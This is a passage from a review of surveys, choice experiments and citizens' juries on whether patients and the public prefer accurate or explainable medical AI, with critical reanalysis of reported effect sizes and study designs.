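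Respondents then saw six pairs of visits, all of which involved AI and cost the same. They chose one visit from each pair, gave a brief reason and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The 12 visits per person gave 36,000 observations.

Bracic and colleagues report average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which measure how much the probability of choosing an option changes when one attribute moves from its baseline to another level, averaged over the other attributes. The researchers assigned all levels at random, so visits with and without a clinician were similar on average in every other respect. The difference in how often respondents chose each kind can therefore be attributed to the clinician.

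The AMCE for a clinician's presence was 0.184, meaning that including a clinician raised the chance that respondents chose a visit by an average of 18.4 percentage points. Respondents had to choose one of two visits, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. If half the visits included a clinician, respondents chose about 59% of those and 41% of the rest, a relative increase of about 45%.

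| Attribute | Baseline | Level | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance | Worse than a general practitioner | Better than a specialist | 0.325 |
| | | About the same as a specialist | 0.248 |
| | | About the same as a general practitioner | 0.191 |
| Clinician | Absent | Present | 0.184 |
| Training data | No information | Representative of the US population | 0.119 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | Approved | 0.111 |
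| Mayo Clinic | Not certified | Certified | 0.111 |
| Local hospital | Not certified | Certified | 0.078 |

Some visits used AI trained mostly on data from white, wealthy men, which made no significant difference compared with giving no information about the data. People may have assumed the worst when they had no information, or not seen why the data mattered for a rash.

Performance had the largest effect, but more than half of it came from respondents avoiding AI that was worse than a general practitioner. The same reasoning as for the clinician gives a choice rate of about 31% for visits with such AI, compared with 50% when the AI matched a general practitioner, 56% when it matched a specialist and 63% when it was better than a specialist. Improving the AI from general practitioner level to better than a specialist raised the choice rate by 13.4 percentage points, less than a clinician's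 presence did. If the survey had not included AI worse than a general practitioner, a clinician's presence might well have had the largest effect.

The University of Michigan's press release, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, overstates these results, since respondents chose about two in five of the visits without a clinician. But they could not reject both visits, so the survey doesn't show how many people would accept AI on its own.

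Explanation was not among the six attributes, so the results cannot show how it ranks against performance. Approval, certification and information about training data show patients how a system was checked, but not why it diagnosed psoriasis instead of scabies. When respondents gave reasons for their first choice, 25.7% mentioned performance and 22.7% mentioned the clinician. Explanation was not among the reasons that at least 100 people gave. The visits did not differ in how much explanation they offered, so respondents had little reason to mention it.

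AMCEs also depend on the situation. A rash poses a moderate risk, and Bracic and colleagues expect different results for other conditions. They add that patients rarely receive the kind of information about performance, training data or oversight that the survey gave respondents.

### Accuracy, cost and waiting time in China

Accuracy may be easier to compare as a percentage than as a description such as "better than a specialist". *Patients' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Applications Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis* (Liu, Tsang and colleagues, 2021) reports a choice experiment, run in China during the COVID-19 pandemic, that varied accuracy from 60% to 100%. It also varied who made the diagnosis (a clinician, AI, or AI with a clinician's confirmation), cost, waiting-room time, time to diagnosis and whether there was follow-up. In each task, respondents chose one of two options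 or neither.

Accuracy had a relative importance of 39.3%, compared with 21.7% for cost. Respondents liked AI with a clinician's confirmation best and AI alone least. The paper's abstract states that 428 of 767 respondents opted for AI diagnosis, but according to the results section, 428 is the number who provided complete data, so the figure does not measure support for AI.

Accuracy's lead depends on the survey including accuracy levels as low as 60%. Its part-worth utility rises from −116.3 at 60% to −2.2 at 80% and 119.4 at 100%. If the survey had started at 80% and the other part-worths had stayed the same, accuracy's share of importance would have fallen to about 25%, slightly below cost at 27%.

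Not everyone put accuracy first. Liu and colleagues used a latent class model, which sorts respondents into groups with similar preferences. In one group, with 41% of respondents, accuracy had a relative importance of 52.8%. But in the largest group, with 52% of respondents, the published coefficients imply only about 12% for accuracy, compared with 31% for cost and 29% for who makes the diagnosis. The overall ranking therefore poorly describes what about half the respondents wanted.

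The researchers obtained similar averages from larger samples in *Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Clinicians Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Liu, Tsang and colleagues, 2021). They used the same attributes and matched 528 people surveyed in 2017 with 528 surveyed in 2020 by age, sex and education. Accuracy had a relative importance of 38.5% before the pandemic and 40.6% during it. Both studies recruited through social media and offered rewards for taking part, so their agreement does not make the results representative of China. Neither study included explanation as an attribute.

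### Choosing between an AI clinic and a specialist

In most of these experiments, people choose between AI systems. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether better performance would persuade people to choose AI over a doctor. The survey company YouGov collected 2,675 responses in the United States in early 2021, oversampling Black, Latino, Asian and Native American people.

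Respondents imagined that their primary care doctor suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea. They could see a specialist or go to a clinic where a nurse took samples and AI did the entire analysis, but insurance would pay for only one. The researchers varied eight details of the scenario, each with two versions. In results weighted to match the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI clinic.

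In one version, the doctor said that scientific studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. This claim multiplied the odds of choosing AI by 1.48, the largest effect of any of the eight details. It would raise a 45% probability of choosing AI to about 55%. The comparison version left out the claim, although everyone read that the AI becomes more accurate with every case. The result therefore shows the effect of telling people that the AI is more accurate than specialists, and some people in the comparison group may have assumed that it was accurate anyway.

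The odds also rose by a factor of 1.27 if staff at the AI clinic would interview patients about their lifestyle and values, and by 1.25 if the doctor presented AI as the usual choice. Disease severity made no significant difference. Among Native American respondents, the statement about accuracy had no significant effect, though that group was small.

The experiment came close to testing explanation but did not test it directly. In one version, the doctor promised to explain the results and consider them in a final opinion, while in the other the results arrived as an electronic message. The promise did not significantly affect whether respondents chose AI (odds ratio 0.88), which Robertson and colleagues found their most surprising result. However, the doctor made the same promise for both clinics, so it gave respondents no obvious reason to prefer the AI clinic. A doctor can also explain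 a diagnosis without knowing how the AI reached it.

Before the survey, the researchers interviewed 24 patients in Arizona, most of them over 50. Most of the patients preferred to see only the cancer specialist for suspected leukaemia, even after hearing that the AI was more accurate.

### Cancer screening and radiotherapy

Newer experiments on cancer care also show strong demand for accuracy, along with a wish to keep specialists involved. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 802 people eligible for screening in Australia, where two specialists normally read each screening mammogram. Respondents chose between programmes that differed in the role of AI, its accuracy, its owner, how well its training data represented women, the use of patients' data and the wait for results. The survey did not include explanation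 as one of these attributes.

The researchers described accuracy as the share of radiologists that the AI outperforms, from 75% to 100%. Each additional percentage point raised a programme's utility by 0.022, or 0.55 over the whole range. Replacing both specialists with AI lowered utility by 1.153 compared with letting two specialists see the AI's results. Ownership by an international company instead of the Australian health department lowered it by 0.840.

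Zhang and colleagues, in their review of choice experiments, list effectiveness as the most important attribute in this study. But accuracy ranks third for the whole sample by the range formula, after the AI's role and its owner. Even the lowest level of accuracy was better than most radiologists, so respondents never had to consider a poor system.

Accuracy clearly mattered most to one group, which made up 40% of the sample. Another 42% mainly objected to AI taking over from specialists. The remaining 18% had strong concerns about AI's role, who owned it and whether its training data represented all women.

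Pearce and colleagues also used their model to predict attendance among women who had been screened before. Uptake would be 21.9% lower if programmes introduced AI at its current accuracy than if they waited until it outperformed every radiologist. This prediction is fragile because it assumes that current AI outperforms 62% of radiologists, a figure that comes from a 2019 study and is below the lowest level respondents had considered. The Swedish trial has since found that radiologists detect more cancers with AI support.

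A second, larger Australian study, *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2025), examined the preferences of 2,063 women and whether information about AI changed them. According to Monash University's *AI and breast screening*, women cared most about accuracy, especially fewer missed cancers and false alarms. They preferred that a radiologist and an AI system read the mammogram together. Women who received more information about the benefits of AI were more supportive of it, but they did not want its developers alone to be responsible for errors. Zhang and colleagues classified none of the study's attributes as concerning explainability.

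Preferences were similar for radiotherapy, where AI can help outline the tissue to be treated. *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment* reports that members of the Australian public placed a high value on systems that were less likely to misclassify tissue. They also favoured AI that assists clinicians over AI that works alone. This survey did not include explainability either.

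### Experiments that also varied explanation

Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 uses of AI that Zhang and colleagues compared across 27 studies. But cost came first in two Australian surveys about tools for sexually transmitted infections, and oversight came first in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, an experiment with labels for a heart-monitoring app. For many of the 17 results, the researchers did not vary explanation, so those results provide no evidence about it.

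Four of the 17 come from one Australian experiment, *Unravelling public preferences for the use of Artificial Intelligence mobile health applications*, in which Vo, Woode and colleagues studied apps that diagnose or help manage heart disease and depression. The five attributes were the accuracy of the results, an explanation of them, data sharing, interaction between people and AI, and the source of funding. Between 559 and 592 people considered each of the four uses. According to Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was the most important attribute in all four and data sharing the least.

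A 2021 study by Haggenmüller and colleagues surveyed 728 "digital natives" in Germany, people who had grown up with digital technology, about smartphone apps for skin cancer. According to Zhang and colleagues' review, effectiveness was the most important attribute and privacy the least, with explainability also among the options. In Haggenmüller's later survey of skin cancer patients, explainability came first. The two studies differed in their respondents, the type of AI and the attribute levels offered, so the respondents alone cannot be assumed to explain the reversal.

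The review's categories are also broad. In a survey of 957 women in China about health chatbots, effectiveness again ranked ahead of explainability, but respondents would pay most for very practical information, which is not the same as a high rate of correct answers.

Eight studies in the review ranked effectiveness ahead of explainability, but three of them surveyed only professionals. The other five, together with Kühne and colleagues' experiment, make six studies in which performance outweighed some form of explanation among patients or the public. One of the six tested only how easy the language was to understand, and Kühne and colleagues combined traceability with monitoring. The evidence that better performance makes people more willing to choose medical AI is much broader than the evidence that they value performance more than an explanation.

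## Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

People usually answer conjoint surveys and vignette experiments alone, within minutes, and may know little about the technology. A citizens' jury instead gives a small group several days to learn about a question, discuss it and vote. In early 2019, two juries in England considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. Large majorities chose accuracy over explanation for two medical uses, but not for recruitment or criminal justice.

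### How a citizens' jury works

For a citizens' jury, organisers choose at most a few dozen people who resemble the wider population and have no special knowledge of the subject. Expert witnesses present evidence and answer the jurors' questions. The jurors then discuss the issue in small groups and as a whole, and vote or write recommendations. Unlike a court jury, a citizens' jury advises on policy, and its members do not have to agree.

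Citizens' juries suit questions in which values conflict. Researchers can measure how many errors a system makes, but how many extra errors an explanation is worth is a value judgement. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes juries as particularly effective for such trade-offs. Earlier juries considered genetic testing, screening programmes and the search for undiagnosed cases of stigmatised diseases.

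A jury shows what a few people think after learning about a subject, which may differ from what most of the public thinks now. The result also depends heavily on which witnesses the organisers choose and how they word the materials.

### The two UK juries

A patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned the juries with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO was working with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on guidance about explaining AI decisions. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*, surveys and focus groups seemed less useful than juries for such a complex subject.

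One jury met in Coventry from 18 to 22 February 2019 and the other in Manchester from 25 February to 1 March, according to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the method and helped to run both. Each jury had 18 members, who received £500 for the five days and £25 for expenses.

The organisers chose these 36 people from 451 applicants, matching them to the English population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They excluded anyone with substantial knowledge of the subject or a stake in the outcome. Thirty-two of the 36 had answered an advertisement on a job website, so the jurors were people willing to spend a week on this work. A third of the jurors had a university degree, compared with 27% of the population.

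The organisers also tried to match the jurors' initial attitudes to those in a national survey of 2,074 adults. When asked how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate, 64% of jurors said "not very" or "not at all" comfortable, the same share as in the survey. Recruiting enthusiasts therefore cannot explain the jurors' later support for accurate but unexplained AI.

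During the first two days, one expert witness described the trade-off between accuracy and explanation and another covered the law. Two more argued for opposite sides, Andre Freitas for accuracy and Alan Winfield for explanation. On the third and fourth days, the jurors considered four uses of AI:

- diagnosing strokes
- matching donated kidneys with patients
- shortlisting job applicants
- deciding which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution

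For each use, the jurors watched an interview with someone with experience of the field. The computer scientist Allan Tucker then told them what kind of explanation each system might give. After discussing the advantages and disadvantages in groups, they voted anonymously and could give up to three reasons.

Both juries had the same facilitators, witnesses and materials. An independent panel of three people checked all the materials for bias towards either side, and the researchers who analysed the jurors' reasons had not designed or run the juries.

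The jurors chose between the same three hypothetical systems each time. The accuracy percentages in the table come from the ICO's report.

| System | Accuracy | Compared with human experts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: expert system, which follows rules written by people | 75% | Worse | Full: people can trace the reasoning from start to end |
| B: random forest, which combines many decision trees | 85% | Equal | Partial: people know which variables matter, but not how |
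| C: deep learning | 95% | Better | None |

Out of 100 decisions, system A gets 25 wrong, B gets 15 wrong and C gets 5 wrong. A juror who preferred A to C accepted five times as many errors in return for a full explanation.

The organisers picked these percentages to make the choice clear, not to represent real systems. The gaps are much larger than in many comparisons of real models, where logistic regression often performs about as well as more complex methods. The votes can show whether jurors would give up an explanation to avoid 10 or 20 errors in every 100 decisions, but not whether they would do so to avoid one error in 100.

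### How the jurors voted

The table combines the votes of both juries. Its last two rows show how many jurors considered an explanation very or fairly important for the person affected, and how many thought it mattered "very much" or "quite a lot" that system C would provide almost none.

| | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
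| Chose B | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| Chose C | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |
| Explanation important | 10 (28%) | 13 (36%) | 24 (67%) | 26 (72%) |
| Lack of explanation matters | 9 (25%) | 4 (11%) | 22 (61%) | 26 (72%) |

The jurors and the accuracy percentages were the same in all four scenarios, yet support for system C ranged from 92% to 22%. So the large accuracy gap cannot fully account for the medical votes. Something about the medical decisions also made jurors more willing to do without an explanation.

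Many jurors who voted for C, the system without explanations, still valued explanations. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors considered an explanation at least fairly important, but only three voted for A or B, so at least ten of the 13 must have chosen C. By the same reasoning, at least five of the ten who considered an explanation important for stroke diagnosis also chose C.

Only four jurors minded the lack of explanation in the kidney scenario, although 13 had called an explanation important. The reason for this is less obvious. Jurors may have expected patients to get an explanation anyway, because they saw telling patients about the decision and answering their questions as part of a doctor's job.

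The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment. In Manchester, the three systems received six votes each, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. The overall 56% for B therefore came mostly from Coventry. People who deliberate together for days influence each other, so 36 jurors provide less independent evidence than 36 people surveyed separately. The majorities for C in the medical scenarios are more convincing because both juries produced them.

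On the last day, the jurors answered general questions about AI decisions. According to the ICO, most thought the importance of explanation depended on the context, and nobody wanted an explanation in every context. Most jurors wanted AI to give similar explanations where humans usually explain their decisions, and only one thought AI should explain a decision that a human would not normally explain. Van der Veer and colleagues argue that rules on explanation should differ between fields, because the medical votes differed from the others.

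### The jurors' reasons

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought mainly about what an error would do to the patient. They expected more accurate stroke diagnosis to save lives, and better kidney matching to reduce the number of rejected organs, each of which could have helped someone else. Jurors also hoped that AI would save money and free doctors for other work. Some considered the most accurate system the fairest, because it could give people equal access to stroke care when no specialist was available.

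The jurors also doubted that patients would have much use for an explanation. One cited evidence the jury had heard that most stroke patients do not ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Another compared a patient who gets a kidney to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls came out. The ICO reports that some jurors thought patients could not change the factors behind the decision, or might not be in a condition to understand an explanation when they received it.

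Explanations were more obviously useful in the other two scenarios. Unsuccessful job applicants could learn how to improve their chances, and offenders could learn what they needed to change. Both could also challenge a decision that seemed biased. Some jurors, however, thought AI might reduce the bias in human decisions.

Accuracy also meant less to jurors in the non-medical scenarios. They did not think there was necessarily one best person for a job, and some doubted that AI could predict reoffending at all. If people cannot agree on what a correct decision is, the claim that a system is 95% accurate is hard to interpret or believe. Some jurors may therefore have rejected system C in these scenarios because they distrusted its accuracy, not because they valued explanations more.

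The RSA, a British charity that promotes social change, had earlier run juries that showed a similar contrast. Participants worried about a lack of explainability when AI was used in recruitment, whereas a key concern in health care was that it would lack empathy.

A minority of jurors wanted more explanation in the medical scenarios. They thought it could help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney. One wrote that patients had a right to know how the system reached its result. Others asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake, or said that people need to be able to question a system in order to improve it.

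One Coventry juror feared that doctors would stop trusting their own judgement if a machine was almost always right. They might then follow its occasional bad advice, especially if it gave no reasons. Another juror worried about bias in kidney matching. Only people who are well enough receive a transplant, so the data would contain little about sicker patients who might also benefit. Nobody raised concerns about bias in stroke diagnosis.

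### Limits of the UK juries

The ICO acknowledges that its materials may have led jurors to favour accuracy. The materials arguably overemphasised the accuracy of some systems and omitted their robustness, meaning how well they cope with unfamiliar conditions. The jurors also could not tell from "95% accurate" how many strokes system C would miss or how many healthy people it would wrongly diagnose.

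The framing may have had a similar effect. According to the ICO, the questions may have encouraged jurors to imagine being among the majority who receive a correct decision. In discussions with the ICO, some people from industry doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. The comparison with a lottery winner has the same weakness. A patient passed over for a kidney may well want to know why, like a rejected job applicant, and two thirds of jurors considered an explanation important for applicants.

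Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the witnesses differed too. For the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from the Stroke Association, a charity. For the non-medical scenarios, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such a system rather than be subject to its decisions. The contrast between medicine and other fields may partly reflect whose views the jurors heard, though it is hard to say which way this would have moved the votes. The researchers did not ask jurors whether the published themes represented their views accurately.

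Some experts reject the choice between accuracy and explanation as a false dichotomy because developers can find ways to explain highly accurate systems. The organisers knew of this objection but wanted a clear choice that would reveal how much jurors valued explanations. Jurors therefore could not vote for a system that was both 95% accurate and at least partly explained.

For the three systems, explanation also referred only to how far people could follow the model's reasoning. The jurors did not consider what an explanation should contain, how it should look or when patients should receive it. A vote for C therefore does not show that a juror would refuse a medical explanation from a doctor or information about how the system had been tested.

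McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed the juries' findings for an information systems conference, using the concept of ambivalence, which means holding conflicting attitudes to the same thing. The official report found a clear preference for accuracy in some settings, but McGrath argues that the findings "might be otherwise" with some additional measures and a wider view of what an explanation could be. The published votes give this argument some support, since most of the jurors who considered an explanation important in the kidney scenario chose the system without one. However, the votes do not overturn the result, because nearly all the ambivalent jurors still chose accuracy.

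### Later deliberations in Australia, Ireland and the United States

Later groups in Australia, Ireland and Michigan did not have to choose between accuracy and explanation. They mostly asked for proof that AI works, information about when and how health services use it, and continued human control.

The Australian jury is the most informative about performance. Carter, Aquino and colleagues invited 6,000 randomly selected households and chose 30 jurors from the 109 eligible volunteers (*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, 2024). In March and April 2023, the jurors spent 15 days learning and talking online, then three days together in Sydney. They had to decide under what circumstances, if any, Australia should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors.

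One of the 15 recommendations, which had unanimous support, was that Australia should approve an AI system only if it performs at least as well as current health care. This rule would probably exclude a system like the UK juries' system A, which was less accurate than human experts, however well it explained its decisions. It would leave open the choice between systems B and C.

The jury's demands for transparency mostly concerned the system as a whole. Developers would have to tell the regulator what a system is for, how well it works, what data they trained it on, and what flaws and limits it has. Health workers would need training before using it. The jurors' notes include the example of a model that detects strokes caused by blockages in large blood vessels but not in small ones. A doctor who knows this can be careful with a negative result, even without an explanation of how the model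 analysed the scan.

The jurors wanted guidelines that would protect patients' right to accept or refuse AI and help them understand procedures in simple language. No recommendation would require AI to give reasons for each result. The closest was a recommendation to "encourage and consider" free and open-source software, partly to make its inner workings transparent. This wording is weaker than the "must" the jurors used for performance.

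Carter and colleagues warn that people who agree to take part may be more civic-minded and interested in the subject than other Australians. The four experts who provided the evidence also co-authored the study, although each had their presentation reviewed by the other three.

Ireland's jury also set conditions for using AI. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes a jury of 24 people who met online and in person between September and December 2024. IPPOSI, a patient and research organisation, ran the jury, whose members were selected independently and at random from 371 applicants to reflect the population. Jurors rated each proposal on a scale from "love it" to "loathe it", and a proposal passed if at least 80% could live with it.

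The jury agreed on 25 recommendations, including a legally established regulator for AI in health care, more transparency and human oversight. O'Keeffe reports in *AI offers enormous potential benefits in healthcare, leading Cork doctor says* that the jurors wanted human oversight at every stage, from development to use. Richard Greene, a doctor on the panel that oversaw the jury, told O'Keeffe that the jurors were broadly in favour of AI but wanted "a lot of controls around it". They also thought patients should know when AI is used in their care and be able to refuse it. Neither Saintraint nor O'Keeffe lists a requirement to explain individual results among the main recommendations.

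Participants in Michigan came closer to asking how the software itself works. *Community perspectives on health AI* (Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) reports on five online events in 2024 with 159 people in total. Each event lasted five and a half hours, much shorter than the juries. The researchers worked with community organisations to reach groups that studies often miss; 35% of participants were African American and 21% were Middle Eastern or North African.

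Participants hoped that AI would make diagnoses faster and more accurate, and they called for rigorous testing before hospitals adopt it. They wanted to know when and why AI is used in their care, what its risks are, who develops it and who regulates it. Some also asked for "transparency of algorithms". They wanted patients and clinicians to make the final decisions, with AI as an assistant or a source of second opinions.

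These views came from open discussions, so they do not show how much accuracy participants would give up for more transparency. Ryan and colleagues analysed 10 of the 25 small-group discussions and found no major new themes in the last ones they coded. Forty-seven percent of participants worked in health care, which may have made them more attentive than the general public to how clinicians would use AI.

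## Opinion surveys and direct trade-off questions

Opinion surveys ask many people a few short questions, and most respondents have not studied the subject as jurors do. When people rate explanation on its own, they usually call it important. Results vary more when people have to weigh it against accuracy. Americans leaned towards accuracy on a slider, most hospital patients in a survey of 43 countries picked an explainable system, and only 8% of people in the UK put accuracy ahead of explanation for AI decisions in general. The surveys differed in both wording and respondents, so the percentages mean little without the exact choice people faced.

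### Rating the importance of an explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the UK, which together used both opinion questions and direct trade-off questions. An AI system counted as explainable if someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms, so that people could understand how it reached them. This definition covers how the system itself reached a decision, not the medical reasons a doctor might give for the same conclusion.

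In the first study, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", in 20 uses ranging from organising photos to diagnosing disease and reviewing parole. The median rating was 4 on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important), with 3 labelled "moderately important". Half the participants read about AI that made recommendations to a person and half about AI that made the decisions itself, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

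The researchers then repeated the study with 258 Americans and 246 people in the UK, matched to the national populations by age, gender and ethnicity. They replaced the word "explainable" with "understandable". The average rating was 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in the UK, so the result held in both countries and with the new wording.

Participants rated explanation about 1.5 points higher for uses that independent raters had classed as high-stakes than for those classed as low-stakes. They also rated it almost 0.6 points higher when the AI allocated something scarce. However, nearly every use that involved scarcity also involved high stakes, so these two studies could not separate the effects.

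A further experiment with 84 Americans separated the effects of stakes and scarcity. It used five scenarios: allocating vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring staff and giving seats to standby passengers. Each scenario had four versions. In the vaccine scenario, for example, the flu was mild or deadly and the vaccine was plentiful or scarce. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49.

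The AI's accuracy made much less difference. Another 261 Americans rated the importance of explanation separately for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. Their ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average was at least 3.72 at every level. In an exploratory experiment, Nussberger and colleagues also found no difference between people who took a patient's perspective and people who took that of the person responsible for the decision.

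### What a rating can and cannot show

A single rating can show that people care about explanation. If the wording stays the same, researchers can also compare ratings between groups, countries or situations. In the vaccine scenario, the researchers changed only the stakes and the supply, so they can attribute the change in ratings to those two factors.

Rating how important explanation is doesn't show what people would give up for it, because they can call it important without giving anything up. Suppose two patients both rate its importance 4 out of 5. To get a system that explains itself, one would accept one more wrong diagnosis per 100 patients, and the other would accept ten more. Despite giving the same rating, they would disagree about most real choices between systems.

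Asking people to rate accuracy as well would help only a little. Many would rate both qualities near the top of the scale, and researchers could not tell from a half-point gap how many more errors people would accept in return for an explanation.

Ratings can even mislead about whether high stakes make people more or less willing to sacrifice explanation for accuracy. When stakes are high, explanation may matter more to people, but the importance of accuracy may increase even more. They would then rate explanation higher yet be more willing to sacrifice it. Nussberger and colleagues found this pattern when they made people choose between the two.

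### A slider between accuracy and explanation

In two of the seven studies, participants moved a slider to show which kind of AI they would prefer in the same five scenarios, from vaccines to standby seats. The slider ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The instructions said that people would ideally want both accuracy and explainability, but that more accurate AI is often less explainable in practice.

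The midpoint counted as 0, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 Americans recruited from an online marketplace, and −0.32 in a sample of 1,344 that matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Both averages are close to 0 but differ significantly from it.

The article labels the ends of the slider in words, and its statistics indicate how long the scale must have been. The 112 participants gave 2,240 answers, and the test of whether their average differed from 0 produced a t value of 12.21. A t value is the average divided by its standard error, which gives

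standard deviation = 0.36 × √2,240 / 12.21 = 1.40

Given how much the answers varied around their average of −0.36, each end of the scale must have been at least about 1.4 points from the midpoint. The average answer was therefore at most a quarter of the way from the midpoint to the accuracy end. The same calculation for the larger sample gives a standard deviation of 1.38 and a similar limit.

On average, people in both samples modestly preferred accuracy, but they disagreed widely. The average answer in each was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. If the answers had followed a bell curve, about 40% of them would have favoured explanation.

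The preference for accuracy was stronger when more was at stake. In the smaller sample, high stakes moved the average answer 0.42 points further towards accuracy, and scarcity moved it 0.30 points. These effects imply an average of roughly 0 when stakes were low and resources plentiful, and roughly −0.7 when stakes were high and resources scarce.

Participants in the smaller study saw all four versions of each scenario, which drew their attention to the differences. In the larger study, each person saw only one version, and the effects shrank to 0.28 and 0.15 points, which Nussberger and colleagues describe as extremely small. In another experiment that did not mention how much the stakes and supply could vary, only the effect of the stakes remained significant.

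The ends of the slider make the answers hard to interpret. A medical system that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself, so even people who care a great deal about explanation have a good reason to avoid that end. This would push the average towards accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues mention that defining accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes may have had the same effect, by making accuracy sound more valuable.

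Participants probably used the slider to indicate roughly which quality mattered more to them, so their answers cannot be converted into a number of errors they would accept. Taken literally, the midpoint would represent an AI that is about half accurate and half explainable, far worse than any system a hospital would consider. An average just to one side of it would mean that people were willing to give up a very large share of accuracy for an explanation, which is hard to believe.

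The averages of −0.36 and −0.32 combine all five scenarios, only one of which, allocating vaccines, was medical. Allocating vaccines also differs from diagnosing disease, because a person refused a vaccine may, like a rejected job applicant, want to know whether the rules were fair, whereas a patient may mainly want the diagnosis to be right. Participants leaned further towards accuracy when they thought a decision required a lot of human expertise, which is tentative evidence that the preference for accuracy could be stronger in diagnosis.

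### Choosing a system for an organisation to use

Offering realistic options avoids the problem of the slider's extreme ends. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) reports an experiment that offered people much the same three systems that the UK citizens' juries considered, from system A (75% accurate and fully transparent) to system C (95% accurate and not transparent at all). Participants read that all three were on the market and already in use for similar purposes.

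The 468 participants, about two thirds of them from the UK, took the role of a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four settings: medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. In the medical setting, the system used images of the eye to estimate a patient's risk of age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina.

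The researchers also told half the participants how often each system was right and the other half how often it was wrong (for example, 95% accuracy or 5% errors). Half of all participants also read that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it.

Across all four settings, the average choice was 1.99 on a scale where A counted as 1 and C as 3, with a standard deviation of 0.82. These figures imply that each system got about a third of the choices, so participants as a whole preferred neither accuracy nor transparency.

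They did lean towards accuracy in medicine. The table shows the shares implied by the published regression coefficients, averaged over the other two details.

| Setting | System A (75%, full transparency) | System B (85%, partial) | System C (95%, none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Criminal justice | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Hiring | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Credit scoring | 37% | 34% | 29% |

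Hunsicker and colleagues write that a preference for performance was about 1.88 times as probable in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, but this figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities. Based on the shares in the table, participants chose system C about one and a half times as often in medicine as in hiring. Medicine differed statistically significantly from each of the other settings, but setting, wording and responsibility together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

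The settings rank in the same order as in the juries, but the share choosing the most accurate system differs. In the juries, 86% chose it for diagnosing strokes, but well under half did so here for the eye disease. The experiment cannot show why, though three differences may matter. A missed stroke can kill within hours, while the participants here were estimating the risk of a slower disease. Jurors spent days with witnesses before they voted, whereas these participants read the scenario and chose in just over two minutes on average. The role also differed, and a deployer may worry about having to defend a system's results to others.

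Describing performance as accuracy instead of errors did not significantly change which system people chose. The odds of preferring a more accurate system were 0.81 times as high with the accuracy wording, but the confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 1.14, so this wording could have moderately reduced the preference or slightly increased it. The accuracy wording did slightly increase how much people trusted their chosen system (by 0.18 points on a five-point scale) and how competent they considered it (by 0.17 points).

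Being held accountable seemed at first to make people favour accuracy (odds ratio 1.45). But 106 people answered incorrectly when asked whether the instructions had held them accountable. Without their responses, the effect was no longer significant, and Hunsicker and colleagues decided not to interpret it.

People who generally trusted automated systems tended to choose the more accurate ones, while people who enjoyed exploring how technology works tended to choose the more transparent ones. The second result suggests that some people want transparency out of interest in technology rather than distrust of it.

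### Hospital patients in 43 countries

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey to ask patients about explanation and accuracy. Between February and November 2023, staff at 74 hospitals in 43 countries handed out questionnaires or displayed them in places such as waiting rooms. The analysis includes 13,806 patients, about half of them from radiology departments.

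One question asked patients to suppose that an AI makes a diagnosis and to pick the option they would prefer:

- "A high degree of accuracy, the decision path is clearly comprehensible (explainable AI)": 70.2%
- "A higher accuracy, the decision path however, is not comprehensible": 29.8%

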